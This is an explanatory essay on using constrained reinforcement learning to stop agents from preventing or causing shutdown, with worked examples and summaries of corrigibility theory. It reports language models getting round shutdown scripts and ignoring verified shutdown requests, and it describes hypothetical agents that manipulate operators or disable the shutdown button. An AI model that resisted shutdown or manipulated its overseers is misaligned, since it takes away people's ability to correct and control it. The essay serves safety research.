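# Can Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning make an agent indifferent to human intervention?

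## Background: human intervention and learning under constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and looks for the highest reward an agent can earn while the cost stays within a limit. The Lagrangian version enforces the limit during training by penalising the cost with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

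Engineers have mostly used these methods to keep agents out of physical danger, but they might also keep agents from interfering with human intervention, meaning any act by which people stop, override or correct an agent. The standard example is pressing a shutdown button. AI safety researchers worry that an agent pursuing reward will interfere with such acts. If designers can measure the probability of an intervention, they can constrain that probability and let training find the penalty that makes the agent satisfy the constraint.

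No published experiment appears to train an agent on exactly this constraint. The closest work is *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), in which agents move through video-game environments under constraints on how often chosen events occur. The arguments for and against the idea therefore rest on mathematical derivations and on experiments with other constraints.

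### Reward, cost and the price of a constraint

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, either directly or by giving each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because the environment and often the policy involve chance, designers train the agent to maximize the expected return.

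The designer has to express everything they care about in that one number. Sometimes this is easy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze, where a reward of −1 per time step encourages the agent to find the shortest path. It quickly gets harder with several requirements. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal and tried to enforce other requirements with hand-set penalties, testing seven sizes for each penalty. When the only extra requirement was to look at a marker 90% of the time, the agent met it with every penalty size, and with many of the sizes, though not the largest, it also did its main task well. When the agent also had to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, two of the 49 combinations of penalty sizes produced an agent that met both requirements and still did its main task well. When it also had to avoid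 running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three requirements and did its main task well.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Altman set out in 1999, leaves the reward alone and adds a cost function and a budget. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the budget. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

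The cost can be anything a designer can measure, such as collisions, energy use or, in principle, presses of a shutdown button. The budget limits the average cost, so a robot with a budget of two collisions per shift may have five in one shift if it has few enough in others to keep the average at or below two.

To solve the problem, most current work, including *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), turns the constraint into a price by means of the Lagrangian:

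L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of constraint violation. One looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest. Suppose a policy exceeds its budget. Then C(π) − d is positive, a rising λ pushes L down without limit, and the policy cannot be the solution. If the policy stays under budget, the smallest L comes at λ = 0, where L is just the expected return. The best policy by this test is therefore the best one that respects the budget. (Whether one may reverse the order, fixing the price first and the policy afterwards, is a question of duality.)

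In practice the two searches run side by side. At the current price the agent trains on an adjusted reward, the original reward minus λ times the cost, and as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, any method for ordinary reinforcement learning can do this part. Meanwhile the training process measures the cost and moves the multiplier:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η (C(π) − d)

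The constant η sets the step size. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 per parcel, each collision counts as 1 toward the constraint, and the limit is two collisions per shift. At λ = 3, a collision cancels the reward for three parcels. If the robot still averages five collisions and η is 0.1, λ rises to 3.3. If the average later drops to one, λ falls by 0.1, and collisions weigh slightly less against parcels. Alternating between updates to the policy and to λ is called primal-dual training. When a constraint fixes a quantity at a set value instead of capping it, λ can also go below zero, which turns the penalty into a reward.

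### Why a reward maximiser has a stake in being stopped

A shutdown matters to such an agent because it cuts off the reward still to come. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small environment around this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a grid walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per time step. One tile in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends at step 100, still losing 1 point per step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption.

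Suppose the direct route takes ten steps. Without the button, the agent is equally likely to get 40 or −100, an average of −30. With the button, it gets 40 minus the number of steps the detour adds. The agent therefore does better on average by using the button if the detour adds fewer than 70 steps, a high limit for a grid at most ten cells wide. This is true even though the reward has no term for the button.

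An agent can also have an incentive to seek shutdown. If shutdown gives a return of 0 and the agent can expect only losses from continuing, it does better by getting itself switched off. Leike and colleagues observe that a reward-maximising agent is indifferent to shutdown only when its expected future reward is exactly zero. They therefore aim for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

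Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves, because continued operation helps with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which shutdown prevents. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews these arguments and an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who argues that if one picks an agent's desires at random, no bias towards self-preservation follows, and one should not give better than even odds that the agent will act to survive. Clark replies that early shutdown sets back any goal that takes time to achieve, wherever the goal came from, but concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Clark's reply seems right for an agent that maximises a known reward, because the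 reward function determines how much reward the agent would lose by being shut down, so nobody has to guess at a distribution of goals.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the most general version of the argument. His First Theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet six conditions and it prefers that a shutdown button stay unpressed, it will reliably pick the action that makes a press least likely. Under the same conditions, an agent with the opposite preference will pick the action that makes a press most likely. The central intuition is a condition Thornley calls Better Chances, under which an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher probability of X.

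One solution would be an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for every pair of options it either prefers one or ranks them equally. In his example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short or long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. The Third Theorem adds that a patient agent will in some cases accept early losses to influence the button later.

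Thornley models the preferences of a trained agent, whatever reward produced them. Training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that it will maximise that reward, so calculations that treat the agent as a perfect maximiser are idealised.

The 2015 definition of a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, by Soares and colleagues already ruled out both preventing and causing a press of the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases the definition as requiring that an agent shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the button, not seek to press it itself, build only successors that respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its goal. Nayebi proved that no single reward function can secure all five properties across a class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off, overwrite its own reward, and reach catastrophic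 states that still yield reward. The proof does not rule out a constraint on the probability of a press, which targets only the two properties about preventing and causing one.

### What experiments on current models show

The best-known test of shutdown resistance in language models comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the test gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered further questions in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2%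 when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, cites the test's finding that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes much of the resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions. In a similar set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the command that would shut it down in only 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when it was told in advance to comply, and to 100% of 1,000 runs when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. The clarified prompt also worked on o3 and o4-mini, even when it added that a newer model would replace them. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4 and does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. A commenter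 objected that a model which resists shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The dispute matters little for an agent trained on task reward, since unfinished work gives it an incentive to resist shutdown whether or not it has anything like a survival drive.

Those models date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of software work and giving the models a tool to check each request's signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in conversations with real developers. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the harder benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on that benchmark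 rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some of this is reasonable caution, because a request the model cannot check may be forged. When fake requests were planted in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 for one.

Doubt about authority does not fully explain the non-compliance. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the request, and the most common stated reason was that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that they measure only what a model does once a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score, and a constraint on the probability of intervention would have to catch that kind of influence.

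Thorstad thinks people read too much into this kind of evidence. He disputes the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He finds the maths experiment weak support for that claim because nothing harmful was at stake, it was a single study of a single task, the stubborn resistance came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the effect in the models DeepMind tried. *ShutdownMod* has since weakened his objections about the single task and single model. Most of its non-compliance comes from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, while Grok 4.6 nearly always complied when it could verify the request. The low overall rates of non-compliance are still closer to what Thorstad would expect than to what a reader alarmed by the earlier figures would expect.

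Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem describes the situation that matters. An agent that is asked to stop may conclude from the request that carrying on would turn out badly, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes will not value a run in which it defied a request the same as one in which it obeyed. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat what he has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The comparison works only if the agent's goals can give weight to requests. A fixed reward for the task alone gives them no weight, so a designer who trains on one has to deal with the incentive to carry on some other way.

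### The button example

A one-decision problem, adapted from what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, shows the incentive in numbers. The agent picks one of three actions: Leave, which does nothing to the shutdown button; Prevent, which makes a press less likely; and Press (Thornley's "Cause"), which makes a press more likely. A run returns 10 if the button stays unpressed and 0 if it is pressed.

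| Action | Probability of a press | Expected return, variant A | Expected return, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Press | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In variant A, an action's expected return is 10 times the probability that the button stays unpressed, so Prevent beats Leave by 2. If an unpressed run returned −10 instead, Leave would be worth −7, Prevent −9 and Press −1, so the agent would press the button itself.

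Variant B gives the agent an extra 1 for choosing Prevent, whether or not the button is pressed, for a reason unrelated to shutdown. For example, the cover that blocks the button might also keep dust out of the machine. This departs from Thornley's definition, under which the three actions may differ only in how likely they make a press. Prevent now leads Leave by 3, with 2 from the lower chance of a press and 1 from keeping out dust. If the agent had no stake in the button, it would still choose Prevent to keep out dust, and the probability of a press would still fall from 0.3 to 0.1. An agent can therefore change the probability of intervention without any incentive to change it.

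The reverse can also happen. A large enough penalty for moving the probability away from 0.3 could keep the agent at Leave even though it still loses 10 when the button is pressed. Can a learned penalty make the agent leave the button alone, and for the right reason?

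## What it means to have no incentive to shift an intervention

A designer who wants an agent to leave a shutdown button alone could want either of two conditions. Under the no-shift condition, the agent's behaviour keeps the probability of a press the same as it would be under a stated baseline policy, such as always choosing Leave. Under the no-incentive condition, the agent's objective gives it nothing to gain by changing that probability. A constraint on the probability enforces the no-shift condition. Most earlier research aimed at the no-incentive condition, under the name of indifference.

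### Paying the agent for an intervention

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This offers little protection if the AI would be worse off blown up, because it then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that the explosion would count as no worse than carrying on. An AI that defected would then probably leave the explosives alone, since disarming them would complicate its plan and gain it nothing.

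The method works without anyone understanding what the AI values. Take a random event X that sets off the explosives when it comes out as 1, and group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the expected utility if X comes out as 1, and U(E₀) the expected utility if it comes out as 0. In every world where X is 1, replace the utility u with:

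v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the AI expects 10 if X is 0. If X is 1, it gets either 1 or 3 with equal chances, an average of 2. The formula adds 8 to both 1 and 3, giving 9 or 11, an average of 10. The AI still prefers 11 to 9, but on average it does equally well whether X is 0 or 1. Armstrong proved that an AI maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X will be 1. He preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that this probability would stay constant. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the arrangement, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place.

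*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post on the same idea, argues against making the AI believe that the explosion will never happen, which might seem simpler. Such an AI would still prefer one outcome to the other, and if it worked out that people had tampered with its beliefs, it might change them back.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what they are taught. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied it to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function covers its normal task and another rewards shutting down. If the designer just switches from the task function to the shutdown function when the button is pressed,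 the agent's behaviour depends on how much utility the shutdown function gives. Soares and colleagues proved that if it gives too little, the agent will do its task less well to prevent a press, and if it gives too much, the agent will do its task less well to cause one. A fixed amount will not stay right for long either, because an event such as winning a lottery can suddenly give the agent more to lose from being shut down.

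They therefore add a compensatory reward, a payment on intervention that depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = V_N(a) − V_S(a)

Here V_N(a) is the task utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and V_S(a) is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Write p(a) for the probability of a press. The agent's total expected utility is then:

(1 − p(a)) V_N(a) + p(a) (V_S(a) + f(a)) = (1 − p(a)) V_N(a) + p(a) V_N(a) = V_N(a)

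The probability of a press has dropped out of the formula, so the agent will not give up any task utility to change it. Once someone presses the button, f(a) is already fixed, and the agent can add to its total only by shutting down well. But V_N(a) is the value of an action given that nobody presses the button, so the formula has the side effect that, until a press happens, the agent plans as if there will not be one.

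Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalised the payment to an agent that must switch from one reward R to another reward R′ partway through a run. Just after the switch, the agent receives:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the most the agent could still have expected to earn under the old reward, R, and V(R′) is what it expects to earn under the new one, R′. They proved that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and optimally for R′ afterwards. They also note that C is not stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), which gives the agent a small incentive to keep C.

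### Events that no policy can rig

The need for compensation arises because the agent can change the probability of the event in question. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event X "unriggable" if it can't. For every history h, and for every pair of policies π and π′ the agent might follow from there:

P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′)

Every policy meets the no-shift condition for an unriggable event, such as the toss of a fair coin that the agent cannot touch. A press in the button example is riggable because the agent's choice moves its probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

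The running example is a robot at a concert venue that sells alcohol. Attendees are equally likely to be adults or under age, and the robot sees only whether they look mature, which correctly indicates their age group two times in three. At the door, the robot can give an attendee an "18 and over" wristband, refuse to give one, or check the attendee's ID, which loses it 1 point. A human then checks one attendee in a hundred at random, corrects any wrong decision about a wristband, and deducts 1 point from the robot for each error. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

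Suppose the robot honestly gives wristbands only to attendees who look mature. Half the attendees get one, and each of them earns the robot a point at the bar. The robot misjudges a third of attendees and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the fines average 1/300 per attendee. If the robot instead gives everyone a wristband, half of its decisions are wrong, and the human catches a mistake for one attendee in 200. The robot is fined for those attendees and earns nothing from them at the bar, but it earns a point from everyone else.

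| Policy at the door | Expected reward per attendee |
|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look mature | 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, about 0.50 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 |

The robot nearly doubles its reward by giving everyone a wristband. Each part of the reward is sensible by itself. A robot rewarded only for its work at the door would judge honestly, and one rewarded only for its work at the bar would serve only people with wristbands. Adding the two rewards together causes the problem, because the robot hands out the wristbands that determine whom it serves.

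Armstrong and O'Rourke remove this incentive by replacing the riggable event with an unriggable one. The venue could reward the robot according to whether an attendee would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. This depends only on the attendee's age, so the robot goes back to judging honestly. The default policy of always checking IDs serves much the same purpose as the baseline policy in a no-shift condition. But the people running the venue lose some control, because changing someone's actual wristband no longer changes what the robot is rewarded for.

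Another version keeps that control by counting a drink only if a human has checked the attendee's ID. The drink scores plus 1 if the ID was valid and minus 1 if it was not. The human picks whom to check at random, so the robot cannot influence which attendees count. It also cannot rule out that a given attendee was checked, so it has to treat them all with care. More generally, if a designer gives an agent a fixed reward whenever an event the agent cannot influence happens, the agent acts exactly as if that event were impossible, since nothing it does can change its reward in that case.

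### What goes wrong when the agent ignores a press

Acting as if nobody will press the button can give the agent a reason to press it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so V_N for building the arm is 10. The compensation meant to remove every reason to cause a press therefore leads the agent to build the arm, and half the time the agent shuts itself down for no reason that any person would endorse.

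A constraint on the overall probability of a press would stop this agent if nobody would otherwise have pressed the button, but not if people would press it half the time regardless of how the coin lands. In that case, the agent could arrange for the button to be pressed on tails and not on heads, which would raise its value from 5 to 10 while keeping the probability of a press at one half.

*Indifference utility functions*, another forum note, instead proposes compensating the agent for the difference between a press that takes effect and one that fails. Tails now brings the agent nothing whether or not the arm presses the button. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, as long as the failures are independent of the coin. This agent no longer ignores presses, but it plans as if they never work and would bet at terrible odds that the next one will fail.

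Compensation also gives the agent no reason to stay capable of shutting down. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when the button is pressed lowers task utility by 1 unit, and that machines that keep running after a press lower shutdown utility by 1,000. The agent compares its options only by V_N, so it avoids the 1-unit loss and writes software that ignores the button. If the button is pressed, the compensatory reward makes up for the 1,000-unit loss. The same applies to any subagent it builds to act on its behalf, and to any change it makes to its own code. Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the problem with the coin, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

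### Setting the instruction from outside

Causal indifference deals with both the arm and the machines. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit it to Taylor (2016), and write the objective as a sum over two imagined worlds:

maximise E[R_N | do(no shutdown request)] + E[R_S | do(shutdown request)]

R_N is the task reward and R_S the shutdown reward. The word "do" means that something outside the model fixes whether the request arrives, whatever the agent or the people around it have done. Ordinary conditioning instead keeps only the runs in which no request happened to arrive. The agent learns nothing about the coin when the button is fixed in the unpressed position, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The agent also has to do well in the world where the request arrives. With equal weights on the two worlds, it writes software that stops the machines, because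 this gives up 1 unit of task utility to save 1,000 units of shutdown utility.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a physical version. A hidden three-sided die almost always lands on a blank side, which leaves the button working as usual. Very rarely, it lands on a side that jams the button or one that presses it automatically. The agent receives utility for its task only if the die jammed the button, and for shutting down only if the die pressed it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those rare runs, so the agent has no reason to do either. Until it sees whether the button has gone down, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions.

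The post also describes two failures. The agent cares only about runs in which the die controls the button, and in those runs a press has nothing to do with what people want. It will therefore bet as if human intentions did not affect the button, and anyone with ordinary beliefs can take its money. The second failure is more dangerous. In the runs the agent cares about, people who press the jammed button and see nothing happen may try to stop the agent in some other way, such as with bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate people in advance so that they don't do this, even though it has no motive to influence the button.

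Carey and Everitt add that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed. The agent calculates as if what the human knows has no effect on whether the request arrives, so it gains nothing by telling an operator about a problem that would make them ask for a shutdown. To prove that the two kinds of indifference lead to safe shutdown, Carey and Everitt had to assume that an agent with no interest in the request will leave the human able to make it when needed. Ordinary compensation also requires the assumption that the agent can still obey when the request comes, whatever it did earlier.

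### Testing for an incentive with a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check for an incentive before training the agent. The method uses a diagram with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and every other relevant variable, and an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. The test for an incentive to control a variable X is to suppose that a different decision changed X while everything else stayed as the actual decision left it. If this would change expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X.

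They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making opinions more extreme. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, no path to the utility runs through the user's opinions, and the system has no such incentive to change them.

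In the button example, the agent's choice affects whether the button is pressed, and the press affects the return. This causal path remains under compensation because the payment depends on the press, but the amounts cancel, so the path gives the agent no incentive to influence the press. The diagram shows where an incentive could arise, but Everitt and colleagues note that it cannot compare the strengths of different incentives. Drawing it also requires the designer to know what causes what, which is easier for a reward function than for the ways a capable agent might influence its operators.

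### Indifferent agents that shift, compliant agents with a motive

Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave side effects out of their definition. If X has no effect on utility, the agent has no incentive to control X, even if every optimal policy pushes X in the same direction. The dust cover in variant B of the button example has this kind of side effect when the agent has no stake in the button.

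Carey and Everitt give a case in which the side effect is on a person. An AI can manipulate its operator, who wants a shutdown half the time and, unless manipulated, requests one whenever they want it. Manipulation also directly raises the AI's task reward, whether or not a request arrives. Both the compensated agent and the causally indifferent agent manipulate the operator, and both obey any request that still comes. The manipulation prevents some requests, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the system had been shut down from the start. The AI meets the no-incentive condition but still changes the probability of an intervention, which a no-shift condition would rule out.

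In the reverse case, an agent stays at Leave only because of a large penalty. It meets the no-shift condition but would still gain from preventing the press if it could avoid the penalty. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because they expect an agent penalized for deception and manipulation to look for exotic ways of influencing people that the designers' definition of deception misses. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of building one that doesn't.

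Thornley has a related worry about training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. The agent could manipulate it by hiding its behaviour, arguing misleadingly, making threats, enlisting other agents or building a decoy button. Training against each of these may produce separate aversions instead of a general one. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent meets an opportunity far more valuable than any it saw in training.

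These objections are weaker against a constraint on the probability of a button press than against a list of forbidden acts. A threat and a decoy button both lower that probability, so both count against the agent even if no designer thought of them. The measured probability can still differ from the real one, but an agent gains by finding that difference only if it isn't indifferent to the press.

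Carey and Everitt point out, however, that people can test conditions on behaviour without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that it maximises anything. The no-incentive condition holds only for the written objective, which a trained agent may not be pursuing.

### Indifference and sensible betting

Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent with a preference about the button will reliably act on that preference. The theorem does not apply to a compensated agent because that agent has no such preference. The drawback, Thornley observes, is that the agent violates one of the theorem's conditions, Option Set Independence, under which an agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available. The compensatory reward depends on what the agent could otherwise have earned, so adding a high-reward option can raise the value of being shut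 down. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, shows that some such drawback is unavoidable. The proof uses two conditions. Under "weak indifference", the agent prefers one action to another if its expected utility is higher both given that the event happens and given that it does not. Such an agent never gives up utility to change the event's probability. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

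In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
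|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting favours the bet on Southland. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Southland with the same bet, because that saves the fee whoever wins. But once he is going to Southland, sane betting favours the bet on Northland, and weak indifference favours sending him to Northland with that bet. This is the option the agent started with, so its preferences are circular. The post shows that a similar problem exists for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

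The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues avoids the circularity by accepting bad bets. In the post's example, an agent that wants paperclips accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

Some replies question whether the conditions are worth having. One commenter describes an AI that is asked to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies or release a virus that makes people smarter sooner and also makes them love the AI. If the risk of shutdown is about zero either way, sane betting favours the virus. The commenter concludes that the agent should weigh worlds in which the button is set from outside, much as in causal indifference. Another suggests that the agent should care only about runs in which it stays switched on. The post's author replies that such an agent would bet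 a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. A third would prefer an agent that wants to be shut down when its users want that, rather than an indifferent one. One possible response is that if such an agent also wants to keep running, it has a stake in what its users want and may mislead them about how helpful it is.

The reply most relevant to constrained learning is that the agent could choose at random. If it tosses a coin between the two bets worth 0.8, it still expects 0.8, and each country has an even chance of winning. The commenter admits that if one of the bets paid slightly more, the agent would do better by always choosing it, and would need some other reason to keep tossing the coin. A no-shift condition provides one if the baseline is an even chance. It also removes the conflict between weak indifference and sane betting. Among policies that all give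 the event the same probability p, expected utility is p times the utility if the event happens plus 1 − p times the utility if it does not, so a policy that does better in both cases also does better overall. An agent that has to match the baseline can therefore bet sensibly, though it may still care a great deal who wins the war.

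## Writing the condition as a constraint

To train an agent on the no-shift condition, a designer has to write it as an expected total cost with a budget, because a CMDP has no other kind of constraint. The probability of a button press fits this form exactly if the designer counts presses in the right way. It is harder to choose a constraint that the agent can satisfy only by leaving the button alone.

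### The probability of a press as a cost

The agent receives a cost of 1 at the time step when someone presses the button and 0 at every other step. If a run can contain at most one press, its total cost is 1 if the button is pressed and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of a press.

The occupancy measure shows how this probability depends on the policy. For a task with a fixed number of steps, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines it as q_h(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. It contains the same information as the policy. If an agent is at a junction at step 3 in 40% of runs, and turns left there in 10% of all runs, its policy at that step is to turn left at the junction a quarter of the time.

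A table of probabilities is an occupancy measure only if the agent acts in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) writes this condition as a set of linear equations. Because the equations are linear, mixing two occupancy measures in any proportion gives another occupancy measure, and some policy produces it.

The expected total cost is each action's cost times how often the agent takes it, as in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Let c(s, a) be the probability that someone presses the button for the first time right after the agent takes action a in state s. Then:

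P(press) = sum over all h, s and a of q_h(s, a) × c(s, a)

The button example has one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action:

P(press) = 0.3 q(Leave) + 0.1 q(Prevent) + 0.9 q(Press)

The expected return is linear in q too, so a designer who knows the environment can find the best constrained policy with standard linear programming software. The formula assumes that people react only to the current state and action. If operators press more often because they have heard how the agent behaved in other runs, the state must include what they have heard.

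Discounting would distort the measure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a press at step 20 would count as only 0.12 of a press, so the agent could lower its measured cost by delaying presses without preventing any.

Repeated presses cause another problem, because they can make the expected number of presses exceed the probability of a press. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. An ordinary safety limit still works, because a cap on the expected number also caps the probability, but the no-shift condition must bound the probability from both above and below. If one run in ten contains three presses and the rest contain none, the average is 0.3 presses per run, but the probability of a press is 0.1. *Towards Probabilistically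 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that limiting the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is not equivalent to limiting its expected total cost. Recording in the state whether anyone has pressed the button, and counting only the first press, makes the expected count equal the probability of a press.

### Two inequalities and a tolerance

Write C(π) for the probability of a press under the agent's policy and p₀ for its probability under the baseline policy. The no-shift condition is the equality C(π) = p₀. Since a CMDP sets upper limits, the designer can split this into two inequalities with a tolerance ε:

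C(π) ≤ p₀ + ε

−C(π) ≤ −(p₀ − ε)

The first sets an upper limit on the probability of a press, and the second sets a lower limit. Both need some tolerance because a designer has to estimate both probabilities from a limited number of runs. An agent that gains from preventing a press will use all of that tolerance. In variant A of the button example, a tolerance of 0.02 lets the agent lower the probability of a press to 0.28 and raise its return from 7 to 7.2.

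Whether a designer needs both inequalities depends on whether the agent is allowed to encourage its own shutdown. Thornley wants an agent that neither prevents nor causes a press. Thorstad drops the ban on causing one, so his version needs only the floor. He does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The floor is the main constraint on an agent that earns reward by staying on, while the ceiling matters for an agent that would gain from being switched off.

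### Blocking some presses and causing others

Because the constraint applies to an average, an agent can satisfy it with shifts in opposite directions. In variant B, where Prevent earns an extra 1 for keeping out dust, suppose the agent chooses Prevent with probability 0.75 and Press with probability 0.25:

P(press) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

Expected return = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75

The mixture gives the same probability of a press as Leave, which returns only 7. It is the best policy that meets the constraint, but it never leaves the button alone. In three runs out of four the agent obstructs its operators, and in the fourth it stops work for no reason they would recognise. Thorstad's one-sided version has the same solution, because the mixture meets the floor exactly.

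In variant A the mixture returns 7, the same as Leave, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. Constrained problems often have optimal policies that randomise, for reasons unrelated to shutdown. But the agent does not need to randomise. If it works four shifts a week, it could block the button on three and press it on the fourth.

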